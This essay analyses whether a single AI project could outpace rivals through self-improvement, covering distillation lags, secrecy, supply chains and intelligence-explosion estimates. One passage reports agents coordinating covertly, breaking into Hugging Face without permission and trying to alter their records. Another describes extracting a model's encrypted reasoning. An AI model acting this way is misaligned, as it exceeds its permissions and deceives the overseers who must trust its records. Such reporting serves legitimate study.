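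Other measurements give similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The four-month lag comes from 70 separate tasks and the seven-month lag from a smaller number of simulated attacks on whole networks. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's estimate that open models are 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. On those figures, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. Mozilla promotes open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

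The newest figures come from Sebastian Raschka, an AI engineer whose tracker runs to December 2026. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that most major open models were two to six months behind on the day their weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. A month later it was still the best open model, so by 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days. Figures taken on release days therefore make the lag look shorter than Epoch's daily average does. Measured at release, the gap was much wider in December 2024, at nearly ten months, according to yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

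The companies at the top also keep overtaking one another. In the scores Epoch published with its three-month estimate, the lead changed six times in about a year and a half. It passed from OpenAI to Anthropic in March 2024, back to OpenAI in May, to Anthropic in June and to OpenAI again in September. Google took it in June 2025 and OpenAI regained it in August. Some of the margins were less than two points, which may be too small to mean much. During that time no company's lead grew as a local takeoff would require.

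These figures don't prove that copying keeps rivals close. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their best weights private, and the 2026 accusations were not about copying among the three. They may stay level because they buy similar chips, read the same papers and run similar experiments. Chinese laboratories also do much of their own research. Followers might have been four months behind even without distillation.

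Mozilla found that the ability of open models doubled every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If the followers are mainly copying, they should slow down as they catch up, because less will be left to copy, but if they're mainly doing their own research, they could overtake the leaders. A sudden improvement in defences against distillation would also test this, because the lag should then grow if copying mattered. OpenAI announced such an improvement in November 2026, too recently to have had much effect on these measurements.

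The measurements also miss models that developers haven't released. Suppose a laboratory uses a new model internally for five months before selling it, and an open model matches it four months after that. The published lag is four months, but the laboratory had the ability nine months before anyone could download it. The open model's developer may also have held its model back, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one. What a leader can do in private matters most for a local takeoff, and public tests can't measure it.

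### Barriers that companies build

Companies make copying harder by publishing less about their methods than they could and by forbidding customers, in their terms of service, to train competing models on the outputs. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Some firms have stopped giving away their best weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, notes that Meta moved from its open Llama models to a closed one, Moonshot tightened its licence for Kimi K3, and delays between announcing a model and releasing its weights have grown.

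Developers also hide their models' reasoning, which would be as useful for training a competitor's models as R1's reasoning was for training its student models. OpenAI therefore encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. In 2026, some operators copied these blocks into new conversations and asked a model there to write out their contents. Independent researchers showed that a company's weaker model could sometimes be made to write out a stronger model's reasoning this way. The providers then blocked the attack.

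OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attempts to recover a model's earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran the test itself, so the results show how well the safeguards resist attacks that OpenAI thought of.

Hiding the reasoning may matter less than these precautions suggest. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model, one on a teacher's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries and answers that ordinary users see. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the first copy usually did better at first. After both were trained further, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested. With less, the other copy did better. A student model evidently learns a great deal from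 ordinary answers, which a company can't hide from its customers.

The strictest barrier is to withhold the model. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It limited access to the strongest of these abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), while preparing a more restricted version for the public. But OpenAI warns that a student model trained on harmless answers about code may pick up skills that are also useful for attacks, so withholding the dangerous answers may not prevent all of the ability from being copied.

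### Do these barriers replace incompatible designs?

Deliberate barriers now have some of the effect that Yudkowsky attributed to incompatible designs in 2008, and they help explain why followers need months to catch up instead of days. Unlike incompatible designs, they can also favor a leader by blocking copying in one direction only. In the 2008 argument, a project that couldn't export its improvements couldn't import anyone else's either. A secretive company today can read its rivals' papers, download their weights and study their products while keeping its own work private. But as the example of the ten firms showed, this alone gives only a limited lead.

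Secrecy is also easier to overcome than a difference in design. Anyone with enough of the right chips could run stolen weights using free software, so the convergence Hanson predicted has made secrecy more important to whoever is ahead. Published weights can't be recalled, so a single leak can end that secrecy permanently.

Contracts are weaker still. According to @IT, developers have mostly treated distillation as a breach of their terms of service because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights. A company in another country may not worry much about breaching those terms. Distillers can also avoid agreeing to them by buying records of other people's conversations with a model, which Tom's Hardware describes as hard to stop.

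Governments can strengthen or weaken these barriers, which they couldn't do with a difference in design. The three American agencies advise companies to slightly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and to share information about suspicious customers. Western laboratories have promised to work together against distillation. If they succeed, the main barrier would be between countries, and companies on the same side could remain close. But when the White House suggested restricting Chinese models in July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter opposing limits on open models, according to @IT. Barriers can also drive customers away. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that Washington's unpredictable rules on access to the best American models were encouraging people to use open Chinese ones.

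A company that sells a model's answers can make copying slower and more expensive, but every answer it sells can be used to train another model. It could prevent this by using its best model only for its own research. Rivals would have no answers to train on and might not know the model existed. They could still learn from published research, new employees and theft, and the company would give up the income from selling access to the model. An AI that improved itself inside one laboratory could not be copied through its answers, whatever its design, for as long as its owners could afford not to sell access to it.

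## Whether one project could grow without outside suppliers

A company that kept its best AI to itself would still need other firms' chips, electricity and money. The isolation Yudkowsky described in 2008 concerned learned content rather than these inputs. An AI project could use nobody else's ideas and still depend completely on chips made in Taiwan.

Depending on suppliers doesn't necessarily shrink a lead. If two companies buy the same chips, but one has software that gets twice as much work out of each chip, that company keeps its advantage. But suppliers can run out of stock, raise their prices or refuse to sell, and they notice large orders. This matters for the local takeoff that Hanson criticised, which starts with a project too small for anyone to notice.

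### Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky"

On 27 November 2008, Hanson posted extracts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", which argued that futurists expect far too much autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. They imagine space colonies that supply nearly all their own materials and energy, although self-sufficient colonies in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants one. Drexler had imagined factories that could each run an entire manufacturing process alone, including quality control and repairs. Hanson suspected that people picture the future this way because their ancestors lived in small tribes that made most of what they needed.

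Hanson thought visions of a local takeoff made the same mistake. For one small group to take over the world, progress in its field would have to depend only on advances the group could keep making by itself, and that progress would have to be enough to win everything else. He granted that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but argued that small groups that trade do too, and remain far more capable.

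### Yudkowsky on absorbing the supply chain

In "Total Nano Domination," posted the same day, Yudkowsky agreed that suppliers limit how far a leader can get. Engelbart could improve his software, but he couldn't improve the chips he bought or lower the price of his electricity. "Your cascades can only go through what you do locally," Yudkowsky wrote, meaning that a group can compound its gains only in the work it does itself.

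Nanotechnology might remove a project's dependence on outside suppliers. A factory that built things atom by atom could make its own solar cells and spare parts, so each improvement would help it produce the next. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups racing to build machines that copy themselves, with one group succeeding a week before the others. He cited a calculation that such machines could spread across the Earth in two days.

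Even so, he didn't think the winner would necessarily take over. It would still have to design weapons or some other means of control, which takes a lot of engineering. Self-copying also comes in degrees. One country's machines might make 90% of their own parts while its rivals' machines make 50%, with all of them buying the rest, so no country may ever get a sudden monopoly.

His main conclusion was that races become less stable as competitors absorb more of their supply chains. When a laboratory today announces a battery that is 50% better, little usually changes, because somebody has to build a factory first. If everyone could build the new design at once, a defence chief might have five minutes before a rival's weapons used it. He guessed that a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let its owner conquer the world, because the computer industry needs chip factories, but that a future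 nanofactory with a library of designs might, because it could make more of everything, including nanofactories.

In the comments under "Dreams of Autarky", Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected automation to increase gradually. Yudkowsky thought human operators would oversee larger and larger systems until some needed no operators. Hanson replied that an automated factory need not be self-sufficient, since different groups could automate different stages and ship parts to one another.

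Yudkowsky replied that the typical computer did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised machines, even though sending information costs almost nothing and specialised hardware does many jobs faster. He admitted that this example "proves nothing". Hanson said both industries had presumably adapted to existing conditions, and asked whether anyone knew which way future conditions would push them.

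Computing has since moved towards Hanson's picture. People who use a large language model usually rely on a distant data centre full of specialised chips. Typically, Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that TSMC needs. No single company therefore comes close to owning the supply chain for the technology that might produce a takeoff.

### Could an obscure project start a takeoff?

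*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that the computing used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, states that frontier AI companies are spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

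Suppose a training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly what outsiders estimated for the largest runs of 2025, and one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice. The run then takes about 40,000 chip-years, so a small group with 1,000 chips would need 40 years, while a company with 100,000 chips would finish in five months. The company's chips would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes.

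The final training run also uses only a small part of the computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it took 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while experiments and other training took the rest. A small project could skip many of those experiments by copying published methods, but it would then depend on outsiders for ideas as well as chips. It would be hard for a large project to go unnoticed. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

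The best case for an obscure project starts from the fact that reaching any given level of ability takes less computing each year. According to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, better algorithms cut the computing required to between a third and a tenth each year. After three years, a run that took 100,000 chips would take between 100 and 3,700. However, the large companies would have had that ability three years earlier. There is also evidence that algorithms have improved faster at the largest scales, by about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5 times at small scales, so small projects may benefit less. The difference could be partly because researchers have concentrated on methods for large models.

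A small group might instead find one extraordinary algorithm and run it on existing hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that a human learns using about 10²⁴ operations. On the assumptions above, 1,000 chips could perform that many in a month. The group could also run many copies of the resulting AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if such AIs need no more computing power than today's models. With a thousandth of that computing power, a group could still run the equivalent of about 20,000 researchers.

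So existing hardware may well be enough for a small project to start a takeoff, as Yudkowsky suspected. But today's methods are far less efficient than human learning. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts might take 10²⁹ operations, a hundred thousand times as many as human learning takes. The small project would have to close most of that gap before companies that can run far more experiments did.

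Rapid growth could more plausibly go unnoticed inside a famous company. Chan and colleagues note that developers use their new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an example from a November 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October without releasing any of them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

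AIs can evade even their own developers for a while. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face. According to Chan and colleagues, they also tried to alter the records of what they had done. A self-improvement programme would be harder to hide, because it would use large numbers of chips for months and the company would have other uses for those chips.

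### Three types of intelligence explosion

Davidson and colleagues divide the process into three feedback loops, based on which part of AI development the AIs improve. AIs could improve software, including training methods, or design better chips. AIs and robots could also build more chip factories, starting with mining the raw materials. The researchers expect AIs to take over software first because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have the data on how people do it.

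They use "intelligence explosion" for very fast AI progress driven by these loops, and name three types. A software explosion needs only the first loop. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs more chip production as well. The table gives their rough estimates of the chance that progress would keep accelerating once AIs did all the relevant work. The estimates leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

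| Type | Slowest step | Chance of acceleration | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models, about three months | 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single company |
| AI-technology | Making large numbers of new chips, many months | 75% | Those owners and, less directly, chip firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea |
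| Full-stack | Building new factories, years | 90% | Many firms and countries, including those with strong heavy industry |

Only the software explosion is likely to concentrate in one company. The full-stack explosion most resembles Yudkowsky's nanofactory, since it includes everything needed to make more of itself, and it is the most likely to keep accelerating. But many owners control its parts today, so it is also the least local, unless one owner first acquires much of the supply chain.

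A software explosion could also stop early. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, progress slows after software has improved about a thousandfold, which they equate to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The leading company would then need new chips to go much further. Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff of minutes, hours or days is now very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes months. Fine-tuning and other quicker improvements to an existing model might allow faster progress for a while.

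### Whether chips would hold back better software

Even a software explosion needs chips, because researchers have to test their ideas on them. Suppose a research project takes ten days, eight for thinking and coding and two for running experiments. An AI that does the thinking and coding a hundred times faster cuts the total to 2.08 days. Research then goes almost five times as fast, but making the AI even faster would hardly help, since the experiments still take two days.

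AIs that do research also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, in which only computing power limits the pace.

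Researchers disagree about how tight this limit would be. According to Chan and colleagues, the few available data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better AI researchers might find ways to learn more from experiments that use little computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing.

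Better algorithms might also need bigger computers to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

in which *C* is the AI's capability, *A* is the quality of its algorithms and *T* is the computing used to train it. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* again to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

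If none of these limits applied, growth could be very fast. Chan and colleagues consider a world in which AIs do all the research, and take the average of estimates from three areas of AI. Software quality *A* then grows as

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^1.39

This growth is faster than the steady exponential growth but slower than the squared growth in the earlier example of a leader and a follower. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is more than ten times as fast after about 17 months.

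Such growth could turn a short lead into a large one. If a rival with the same number of chips followed the same path three months later and copied nothing, the leader's software would be about 1.6 times as good when the rival started and 14 times as good at month 17. But the estimates behind the exponent are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down. The data also come from years when computing grew rapidly, which may have made research look more productive than it would be with a fixed number of chips.

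Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. AIs can produce their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers quickly. In biology, they may have to wait for laboratory results.

AIs might therefore become much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call skill at improving algorithms narrow ability and skill at other work broad ability, and they expect narrow ability to accelerate first. Some researchers think that broad ability depends on data from many real uses. An AI company would get such data mainly from customers, as the car company in Drexler's example does from its cars. In an extended version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, economic activity provides both data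 and the money to buy more chips, so a company that hid its best AI would get less of both. They also suggest that a narrow AI might reduce the need for data by discovering how to make models learn new tasks from very little of it.

### How strong the feedback is today

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company produced it. Staff compiled about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 internal records, messages and documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AIs did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was on a six-level scale.

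By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. A Claude model did the rating, so a mistake in how Claude judges its own role could affect the whole index. Even an accurate index would measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the company improves its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude was producing so much code that human review had become the bottleneck.

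Cunningham and colleagues set a stricter test, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress must speed up even if the number of human researchers, the computing used for training and other outside inputs stay fixed. This is close to asking whether a company could take off on its own. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% more computing, or algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.
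2. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so 15% more effort should produce roughly 15% more efficiency.
3. Each point must therefore make AI research about 15% more productive for the process to sustain itself.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models 16 points apart. The earlier one had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point. They concluded that AI progress was not yet sustaining itself, though the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

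This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. One estimate the paper cites has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 1.55-fold for the true gain from AI, which would be only about 3% a point. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

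METR's November report on Anthropic is more recent. According to The Indian Express, METR investigated for 11 weeks and found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of it, as of October 2026, to AI. It saw no significant bottlenecks to further progress. Human researchers still directed the work, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

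This is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could continue alone. The acceleration did not require training compute to grow faster than before, but that doesn't show it would have happened with compute held fixed. Better assistants could also have doubled the pace once, whereas a self-sustaining process would keep accelerating.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, a gain of 15% a point, productivity doubles after about five points. If the reports were accurate and the newer model was fewer than five points better than Mythos 5, the feedback may have crossed that threshold. But workers' impressions of their own productivity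 are unreliable, and the threshold applies to all research effort, including experiments, which AI may speed up much less than it speeds up a person's work.

### Programs, companies and countries

Self-sufficient growth is least plausible for a single program. A program doesn't own chips or pay for electricity, so it can grow only by using its developer's resources or stealing other people's. Stealing enough computing power to matter would take it away from paying customers, some of whom would probably notice.

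A company is in a better position, at least for a while. It can use the chips it already has to improve its software, and if the feedback is strong enough, it might get far ahead before rivals could copy its methods. It would still have to pay for electricity and keep its investors' support. Even a leading company can run short of computing power. In the spring of 2026, demand for Anthropic's coding product led to frequent outages and a computing shortage, according to Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*.

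Lasting self-sufficiency is most plausible for a large country or a group of allied countries. The United States has most of the world's AI computing and most of the leading developers, but it depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to make its chips. China has a stronger industrial base, which could matter more if progress depended on building factories quickly. Either country would probably need years to make everything its AI industry uses. A company that pulled ahead through software alone could therefore still depend on foreign suppliers for its next chips, and on governments that had noticed its lead.
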